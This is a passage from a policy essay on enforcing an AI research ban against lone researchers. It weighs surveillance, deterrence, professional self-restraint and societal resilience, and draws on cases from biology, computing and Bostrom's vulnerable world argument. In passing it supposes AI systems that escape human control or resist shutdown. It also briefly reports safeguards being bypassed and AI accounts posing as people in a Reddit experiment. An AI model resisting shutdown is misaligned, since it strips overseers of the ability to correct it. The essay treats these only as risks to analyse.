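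Police could find much stronger evidence with a search warrant, because researchers benefit from keeping notes and records of their experiments. But police would first need a reason to suspect a particular person. The treaty's inspections are a poor substitute, because they would require consensus on its Executive Council, led by the United States and China, and each country would face at most 20 a year. That may be enough for suspected data centres, but national police would have to carry out any searches of homes.

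Stings could target people willing to join a covert project or chip owners willing to supply one. A researcher who wants to work alone would ignore an invitation to join, but might well answer an advertisement for cheap, unregistered chips.

If all seven failed, reviewing training runs could still limit the damage, because someone who discovered a better method on a few hidden chips might need a large cluster to use it fully. Scher would have inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods, and the draft treaty similarly allows only approved methods in medium-scale runs. These checks would keep the new method off the largest machines, but the researcher and anyone who received the method could still use it on hidden ones.

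*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which includes an earlier list of measures for halting AI, rated the tracking of key researchers as technologically ready and surveillance of research activities as needing significant further effort. The ratings don't cover whether the measures would be lawful or would catch many people. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the set of methods as "to some extent a kitchen sink approach".

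### How much a ban would deter

A ban is easiest to enforce against people it deters from starting the research. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because people and companies usually obey the law, partly for fear of getting caught, and because investors would withdraw. Scher cites general work on deterrence but no data on scientists who faced a ban, and says the figure depends on how credible enforcement is.

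The estimate also covers total effort, most of which currently comes from companies with large budgets. If those companies stopped, effort could fall by 95% even if every determined individual carried on, so the figure provides little evidence about the lone researcher.

*Why a research ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies would handle the rest. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network.

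If one person in a thousand continued the research, that would be five of the 5,000 technical staff, or 70 of the conference attendees. If people decided independently, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 would continue is over 99%. So even if this guess is right, for the ban to work, the police would have to find nearly everyone who continues.

The number of researchers who continue after a ban also depends on whether they accept the reason for it. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of earlier attempts to limit science, American export controls on encryption met determined resistance by the early 1990s from people who thought the policy was unreasonable. Activists printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, on the internet. MIRI expects a research ban to work much better if people widely believe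 that the research could kill everyone, since researchers who don't believe this are the most likely to continue.

### Where to draw the line

Nobody has yet written a workable definition of restricted research. Article VIII would cover methods that "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" reduce the compute required, but gives no number for either. Scher and Barnett both leave the question of what to restrict out of scope. Barnett and colleagues judged that it would take significant effort before anyone could define and prohibit dangerous algorithmic research in practice.

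Nuclear secrets are easier to define than dangerous AI research. *Restricting dangerous research* gives the example of the exact critical mass of uranium-235, which a censor can recognise. A censor usually can't recognise a dangerous AI method in the same way, because whether it is dangerous often depends on how people use it. For example, a technique that cuts a hospital's computing bill may also cut the cost of training a frontier model.

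Data makes the problem worse. Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. If so, a ban limited to algorithms would miss much of the progress, but extending it to data could affect people who don't see themselves as doing AI research. A teacher who assembles a very good set of worked mathematics problems for a tutoring program might also produce material that improves general-purpose models. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated training data or the subjects it covers, but says that data improvements may be hard to define in an agreement.

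MIRI replies that a standing body should settle the details. The Research Controls division would issue rulings and update them, much as the US National Nuclear Security Administration decides what counts as a nuclear secret. Scher adds that researchers could register their plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make it harder for offenders to claim they had misunderstood. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another model. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how much legitimate use they have.

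This answer works well for the clearest cases. An engineer who continues a company's cancelled frontier project at home knows that the work is forbidden, wherever the exact boundary lies. The answer is weaker near the boundary, where Scher admits that predicting the effects of research is difficult. A division that kept changing its rulings could also criminalize a project that was legal a year earlier. Adjustable categories are reasonable for deciding what to review, but a crime punishable by prison needs a definition that people can understand before they act. Until someone writes one, governments would do better to reserve criminal penalties for the clear cases and use warnings or reviews for the rest. Constitutional protection of speech may narrow the definition further.

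### How governments could misuse the monitoring

A government that can question researchers, track their jobs and read their messages can do the same to its critics. Scher concedes that the risks include political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Well-meaning officials could also write the rules badly and stop harmless work.

The paper setting out the draft treaty accepts that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argues that the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. It says that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. To limit abuse, it proposes narrow legal powers, control shared between countries and more transparency. It also notes that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict the publication of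 nuclear research.

The comparison persuades only readers who already think that superintelligence is near and that somebody could control it. Anyone who doubts either point would be accepting a definite loss of privacy to prevent an uncertain danger. The draft's safeguards are sensible but general, and they do not specify what evidence an official would need before searching a researcher's home or reading private messages.

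Scher's preferred safeguard is to have software review code or AI use and pass only suspicious cases to a human inspector, which could protect the privacy of most people at a large company. This would not help much with a lone researcher, whose computer is outside the system. Most methods that could reach that person are intrusive, including intercepted communications, home searches and stings. Tips are the main exception. Scher considers whistleblowing minimally invasive, and MIRI describes whistleblower protection as easy to set up. But a tip has to come from someone who knows about the work, most likely a friend or former colleague, and is willing to report it.

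## The case for relying on the profession

A friend or former colleague who learns of a secret project could tell the researcher to stop instead of going to the police. The case for relying on the profession is that this often works better.

A colleague who trains models for a living could tell from a short conversation whether a "hobby project" might halve the cost of a frontier model, while a police officer might not be able to tell even after reading the code. Colleagues can also judge case by case, without the precise definition that a criminal law needs. They tend to hear of a project first, because researchers ask each other for advice, complain about bugs and boast. They also control much of what a researcher wants, including jobs, grants, publication and the good opinion of people the researcher admires, and they can withdraw any of these without proving a crime.

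Persuasion can also start earlier than policing, when the project is only an idea, and it requires no searches or intercepted messages. An engineer who thinks critics exaggerate the danger may dismiss a senator's warning but listen to a former supervisor.

### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known success of this kind comes from recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

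By 1974 other laboratories could do similar work, so one scientist's restraint was no longer enough. That April, Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they wrote an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone only the experiments the group thought most dangerous until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and any that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

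Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. Grace, who studied the meeting as a possible precedent for other risks, describes a group of mostly scientists designing safety guidelines for their own research. The guidelines let most of the work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the guidelines into conditions for the research it funded.

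Several things made the pause easy to keep. It lasted about seven months, allowed most of the field's work to continue and had a set date for a decision. Few people could do the experiments. If 100 people each had a 0.1% chance of breaking a pause, the chance that at least one would is 9.5%, far lower than for the thousands who could continue frontier AI research. A biologist would also have gained little from a secret violation, since the reward for such an experiment was publishing it first.

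Compliance was less consistent once the work had commercial value. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe for the purpose. The team destroyed the material, and the public learned of the episode months later from the journal *Science*.

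### Keeping anyone from making mirror bacteria

Biologists are now attempting a more ambitious stop, an indefinite one on creating mirror bacteria, agreed before anybody is able to create them. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness. The amino acids in proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the fear that such a bacterium could evade immune systems and natural predators, and that most antibiotics would not work on it.

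In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the signers had been trying to make them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds, and notes that the group included recipients of a 2019 grant from the US National Science Foundation to build synthetic mirror cells. These researchers had the skill, the money and a scientific motive to continue, and they gave up the goal though no law required it. Their decision is probably the best recent evidence for relying on a profession.

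The effort has since spread to funders and governments. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly declared that mirror organisms should never be created, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating them, in a footnote to its definition of dangerous research. Scientists who fail to recognise and report research that turns out to meet this definition can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

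That policy has two gaps relevant to a lone researcher. Stopping privately funded work would require new legislation, and the policy generally does not restrict purely computational research. Some microbiologists already think it goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories will hamper the response to outbreaks.

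The scientists agree much more about mirror life itself than about the steps towards it. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, argues that hard limits on basic research are premature. A ribosome is the machine that makes a cell's proteins. A mirror version could speed up drug discovery, but some scientists think nobody should build one. Zhu has joined a voluntary effort to prevent the creation of dangerous organisms, and proposes that regulators wait for a warning sign, the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness assembled from parts. Others doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that they would compete poorly and were unlikely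 to survive well.

The agreement has not yet been tested, because scientists give up little by forgoing work they can't yet do. When Ireland (2026) surveyed the field in July for *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, no group was known to be building a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to do so in ten to 30 years. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the Harvard geneticist George Church already worries that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could start from published work. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe told Ireland that many experts at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but a lot of them found current safeguards insufficient after working through scenarios of how mirror life might come about.

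David Baltimore, a biologist who attended Berg's 1974 meeting, later saw the same method fail. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the gene-edited babies, which some scientists had known about and kept quiet. Baltimore chaired the summit where He spoke, and told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Three years earlier, a summit committee that included Baltimore had called such use of gene editing irresponsible under existing conditions. In a later essay, *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge wrote that they knew of no further attempts but were reluctant to credit the summits' statements.

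### Four cases from computing

Computer scientists have no equivalent of Asilomar, but they have tried to restrain one another several times.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy using computing power that Google gave researchers for free. In June Leahy announced the project and promised to publish the model on 1 July. OpenAI staff and Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, contacted Leahy.

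By Leahy's account, the decisive argument was about precedent. GPT-2 might be harmless, but one day a laboratory would withhold something dangerous, and it would need to trust outsiders not to publish a copy immediately. About a week after the announcement, Leahy decided not to release the model, which in any case performed worse than the original.

Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy on 22 August. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, also free from Google, and argued that withholding a model made little sense when others could reproduce it so cheaply. Persuading Leahy had therefore delayed the first public copy by about seven weeks. OpenAI released the original in November. This is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, since one well-meaning replicator's restraint had little effect once a second team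 disagreed.

In 2020 Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group that trained language models and published them openly. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, further trained one of those models on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racism. He then used the model to run bots that wrote over 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. Some users became suspicious of an account that posted around the clock from the Seychelles. AI researchers generally learned of the experiment from Kilcher's video in June 2022, after the bots had stopped.

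Hugging Face, which hosted the model, restricted and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. In an open letter signed by several hundred people, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford condemned the deployment and acknowledged that the AI community lacked shared norms for releasing such models. Kilcher dismissed the criticism and asked for evidence that anyone had been harmed. The pressure worked on Hugging Face but not on Kilcher, who had his audience on YouTube and needed nothing from the signers.

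The volunteers who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had more power over the people who misled them. In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to submit deliberately flawed changes, to test whether reviewers would notice. None of the flawed changes entered the software, but the maintainers didn't know about the experiment until the researchers publicised their paper months later. In April 2021 another student in the same group submitted useless changes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took these for another experiment and banned contributions from the entire university.

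The university's computer science department suspended the research the same day, and within a week the researchers had apologised and withdrawn their paper. The ban worked because the maintainers controlled something the whole department valued. It also punished many people who had done nothing wrong and gave them a reason to press for a quick settlement. Volunteers then had to recheck 435 earlier contributions from the university and found the great majority sound.

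In the fourth case, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum with millions of members where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators didn't know about the experiment until the researchers wrote to tell them.

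The moderators complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first declined to block publication. The moderators then made the experiment public in April 2025, and Reddit threatened legal action. Within days the researchers agreed not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but the advice was not binding. Colleagues on the committee had therefore seen the problem before the experiment began but had not prevented it.

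### What an AI researcher has to lose

None of the four cases involved someone who wanted to stay hidden for good. Leahy announced the model, Kilcher made a video, the Minnesota group wrote a paper and the Zurich group contacted the moderators. Critics could act because the researchers had disclosed their work, usually after the fact. Peer pressure is therefore untested against a lone AI researcher who tells nobody.

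The sanctions are also weaker in AI than in some other professions. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, after which practising is a crime. AI researchers need no licence, so no professional body can expel them from the field. Colleagues also have no shared ban to enforce, so the people who condemned Kilcher's 4chan bots could not point to a rule and had to argue that his conduct was wrong.

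A shutdown order would set the rule, but it would also break up the teams at frontier companies, so an engineer who broke the rule would no longer have daily contact with colleagues who might recognise the work. Threatening to end that engineer's career in frontier AI would achieve little, because the shutdown would already have ended it.

Many people can do AI research without a journal or a grant. Someone with savings can rent a few chips and publish under a pseudonym, or not at all. AI systems can write much of the code, so the researcher needs fewer collaborators, any of whom might object. People who reject the ban might admire someone for breaking it, and their respect could replace the respect the researcher loses elsewhere.

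Most researchers still want careers and collaborators. They also want credit for their discoveries, which requires telling someone. A method that works on eight chips is more valuable to its inventor if someone with a large cluster tries it, and that person may refuse or report it. Even after a shutdown, a former frontier researcher would probably want a job in medicine or ordinary software, and would not want to explain a secret project to a new employer. Companies that supply chips or host models can also support the profession's judgement. Both copies of GPT-2 relied on free computing from Google, which Google could have made conditional on not publishing.

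I find this reply convincing for most researchers, but the people it leaves out are the ones who matter here.

If 10,000 people could continue the work and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so, about ten would continue on average. If colleagues talked 99% of would-be violators out of it, the chance that anyone continued would fall from near certainty to 9.5%. If they persuaded only half, it would still be over 99%. In the GPT-2 case, colleagues persuaded one of two teams. Two teams are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the calculation shows how high that rate would have to be.

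### How far AI researchers agree

Many of the scientists closest to creating mirror life publicly agreed that nobody should create it, an advantage that AI researchers lack. The nearest equivalent in AI is an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ...", along with strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning.

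The statement shows that some of the field's leading researchers support a ban. A researcher who refused to continue after a shutdown would be siding with them, and a colleague who objected to a secret project could cite people whom the researcher running it respects. This has some value, since Leahy changed course after hearing from people who took the question seriously.

The number of signatures does not show what share of AI researchers agree, because the signers include public figures and members of the public, and researchers who disagreed could simply not sign. A 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences is a better guide to opinion, though it is older. In it, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The question was about risk, so even these respondents may not favour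 a ban.

Signing the statement on superintelligence also doesn't commit anyone to stop working. An engineer could sign it sincerely while developing cheaper training methods at home, believing that these are a long way from superintelligence. Biologists have the same disagreement about the mirror ribosome, but they have perhaps a decade or more to settle it before anyone can build the organism. AI researchers would have to agree on which steps to give up while many of them are already taking those steps for a living.

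## The case for preparing society for those who do not comply

Chip controls, a research ban and pressure from colleagues could all work well and still miss somebody. Suppose that 10,000 people are able to continue dangerous AI work, and that each has a 10% chance of doing so if nothing stands in the way. A ban deters 99% of those who would continue, colleagues talk half of the rest out of it, and the police catch 80% of the remainder in time. Each person's chance of getting through is then:

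0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001

If 10,000 people are capable of continuing the work, and each independently has a 0.01% chance of doing so without being stopped, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The 0.01% is a guess, but a low one. The number of capable people will also grow as methods get cheaper, and a shutdown with no end date has to hold every year. People who favour preparation conclude that governments should put more effort into reducing the harm if someone succeeds.

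### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner rejects non-proliferation as the answer. She uses the term for an indefinite effort to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. She still accepts most of the case for strict controls, agreeing that AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, that some people will try, and that one attack could be catastrophic.

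The objection depends on what a policy targets. A frontier target covers the most advanced models at any given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as a model's ability to help a novice attack the US power grid. Building a model with that ability may be extremely expensive at first, but it soon gets cheaper, so a government has to watch more and more people to contain it. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

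Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

Cybersecurity defenders recently had about five months to prepare before advanced AI hacking abilities became openly available. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks entirely on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published an assessment of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI with similar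 abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer gap, based on test scores.

After someone finds a vulnerability, a developer has to write a fix, and every hospital and bank that runs the software has to install it. In late October so many critical vulnerabilities became known that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that cybersecurity responders were under strain and takes this as a sign that the system was working. The strain also suggests that five months was too short to finish the repairs.

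A power company that needed 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment, but had only a five-month buffer, would be exposed for 13 months. A reliable forecast a year before the capability appeared would cut that to one month. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities. She also supports limited delays in releasing models, which lengthen the buffer by pushing back its end.

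Toner admits that the buffer could still be too short. For example, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A lone researcher working with open weights could find such a technique.

After a shutdown, the time society had to prepare would depend on what the researcher achieved. If the researcher only reproduced a company's earlier work, everyone else would have had years to prepare. But defenders can start preparing for a new capability only when they learn of it, and they learned of Mythos Preview because Anthropic announced it. If a lone researcher secretly got past the point where the companies had stopped, defenders might not find out until there was an attack.

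### Limiting the harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes preparation more broadly, using "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or costly, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. The table applies these three categories to two kinds of attack. The measures for the power grid come from that paper, and those for disease come from Toner, who offers them as a non-expert's sketch.

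| Type of measure | Attack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance | Detecting intruders; international agreements to prosecute attackers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | Using AI to find and fix software flaws | Developing a universal flu vaccine |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Disease monitoring; stocks of protective equipment; rapid vaccine production |

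These measures work without anyone knowing who built the AI model. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whether the customer used a released model or a friend's private project. Many also help when AI is not involved, such as backup power at a hospital after a storm.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. This process can be slow, and they point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

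In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations can adjust. That slow adjustment is a problem for their proposal, because a hospital has to retrain staff and replace old systems before it is safer, while an attacker can use a new model immediately.

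Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this advantage for attackers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their main evidence that defenders can cope is earlier software tools, which for years have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites.

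Resilience also needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government is bad at. They understand why officials prefer to restrict a few AI companies. But they warn that if restrictions are the main defence, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could make them ineffective. A lone researcher might make that breakthrough, and it would do the most harm in a society that had relied on it not happening.

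### The liberty argument

Preparing society avoids a moral objection to policing individuals. Private AI research looks much like ordinary programming, so an authority searching for one hidden researcher has to watch many innocent people. If ten out of 10,000 capable people continue, there are 999 innocent people for each offender. If cheaper methods let ten million programmers do the work and still only ten did, there would be almost a million innocent people for each offender.

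Monitoring harms innocent people even if nobody accuses them. A programmer who knows that officials may read private messages might avoid lawful research close to what the ban prohibits, or stop criticising the ban.

The powers may also outlast their purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan note that once governments had built the system for controlling nuclear weapons, they did not have to rebuild it every few years. Controls on AI would have to expand each time a dangerous capability became cheaper, and the next powerful technology would bring demands for more controls. Officials might first restrict open-weight models and later restrict researchers' movement between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the United States accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

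Their other examples show that governments sometimes retreat. Courts and later administrations rolled back the American restrictions on encryption. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. New powers don't always last, but people may have to fight for years to remove them.

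Kapoor and Narayanan are most suspicious of measures that act before there is evidence of harm, burden people who are not responsible for it, and bypass normal lawmaking. General monitoring of programmers does the first two even if a legislature approves it. A search warrant based on a colleague's tip is much less objectionable on these grounds, because it concerns one suspect and a judge has to review the evidence. The liberty argument is therefore strong against monitoring a whole profession, but gives little reason to leave a known offender alone.

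### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Tolerating a few undetected offenders makes sense only if society can survive what they do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would follow if society could not.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students forced out of the field would wonder why, and some would work out the secret. Somebody who opposed the ban might publish it. Confiscating all the glass and metal would be hopeless. From cases like this, Bostrom builds an argument that runs roughly as follows:

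1. If technological development continues, it may produce something that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction easily.
2. Nobody can un-invent it, and secrecy fails because other people rediscover it.
3. In a large population, a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves.
4. The threat of punishment does not stop those people, and there may be no effective defence.
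5. The authorities would then have to stop every attempt before it succeeded.

The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

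Bostrom calls the people in step 3 the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Changing some of their minds would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a future technology, so Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. If the possible range covers k powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the probability of devastation by about log₁₀(2)/k, or 0.3/k. That is ten percentage points if k is three and five if k is six.

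Bostrom describes an extreme form of surveillance, the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 a person each year, under 1% of world economic output. Every country would have to take part, since an attacker could work from any that refused. Governments might need to build the system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave them only days or hours to respond.

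Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a dictator, and he takes no position on whether anyone should build it. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

A lone AI researcher usually would not belong to the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to cause destruction. An engineer who thinks critics exaggerated the danger, for example, wants the work to turn out well. Bostrom's argument would apply if the engineer's method reached someone in that group. The engineer might also build an AI system that nobody could control, without any bad motive.

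### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says that nobody has produced data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, since such cases could equally show the dangers of too much government.

The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about the risk from a new technology. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spreads across the planet, and they would have found no sign of the danger in their earlier records.

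Nielsen also argues that whether a simple recipe for catastrophe exists depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. A virus that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in another that already has immunity. Preparations such as vaccines and secure software could therefore remove some of the vulnerabilities that the surveillance Bostrom describes is meant to contain.

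Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression could create more of the people Bostrom fears. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but a system that watches eight billion people would need to radicalise only a few of them to add to the danger. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. That would help a government decide which AI research to restrict, though it would not reveal who was doing that research at home.

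### Whether society could recover

Like supporters of preparation, Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones and accepts that a vulnerability ends once people can afford an adequate defence. Toner says the case for adaptation buffers covers people misusing AI, but she is much less optimistic about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage could become permanent before society responds.

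The disagreement is about whether one person's AI work could do harm that society can neither absorb nor undo. A cyberattack on a power grid may kill people, but engineers can restore the power and fix the flaw before the next attack. An engineered disease is harder to deal with because it could spread faster than vaccines can be made. Recovery might be impossible if an AI system resists being shut down. Bernardi and colleagues suggest removing harmful AI systems from positions of power, but that works only while people can still remove them.

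A society that survives an attack can learn from it and lower the chance of another, but it can't do this after an irreversible disaster. A 1% chance of such a disaster each year amounts to a 39% chance over 50 years.

If a lone researcher can only repeat known work or make an existing model somewhat more dangerous, governments should put most of their effort into preparation and prosecute the offenders they find. If a few chips at home were enough to build an AI system that nobody could stop, backup generators and vaccine factories would not help. Governments would then have a much stronger reason to monitor individuals, although they might have to look inside every home to find all of these researchers.

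## How much one person can do with a few chips

Supporters of chip controls and supporters of a research ban disagree about how much one person could achieve with 16 chips or fewer. The answer depends on whether the person is trying to train a frontier model from scratch, invent a training method that someone with more chips could use, or alter an existing open-weight model. These goals take very different amounts of compute.

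### Training a frontier model

Nobody can train a frontier model at home with today's methods. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as the draft treaty assumes, 16 H100s would need about 200 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting more chips would shorten the run, but it would still take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million even at a dollar each. Finishing within three months would take almost 13,000 chips, and a cloud provider would notice a private customer who wanted that many.

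AI agents could write the training code for a lone researcher, but the researcher would still need enough chips to run it. A few chips would be enough only if the compute required fell by a factor of hundreds, so the dispute is mostly about who can find methods that need less compute, and how much compute it takes to find them.

### How much compute past inventions took

The main evidence is Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the source of Scher's claim that about half of recent innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a research ban, and the result supports that position. But the paper lists its estimates for every method, so anyone can check them.

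Barnett listed 36 methods used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found the paper that introduced each one. For each paper, Barnett added up the operations in all the training runs it described and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The two numbers measure different limits, since someone with one chip can perform a very large number of operations by waiting, but can't test a method for coordinating 500 chips.

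The table gives six of the methods. The last column again assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100.

| Method | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s | Time on one H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting a model's weights | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | 5 hours |
| The transformer design | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 11 hours |
| SwiGLU, a component of the network | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 6 days |
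| PTD-P, a way to split training over many chips | 2021 | Negligible | 485 | Not possible |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one step | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 7 days |
| DeepSeekMoE, a design that uses part of the network for each word | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Not reported | 3.8 years |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

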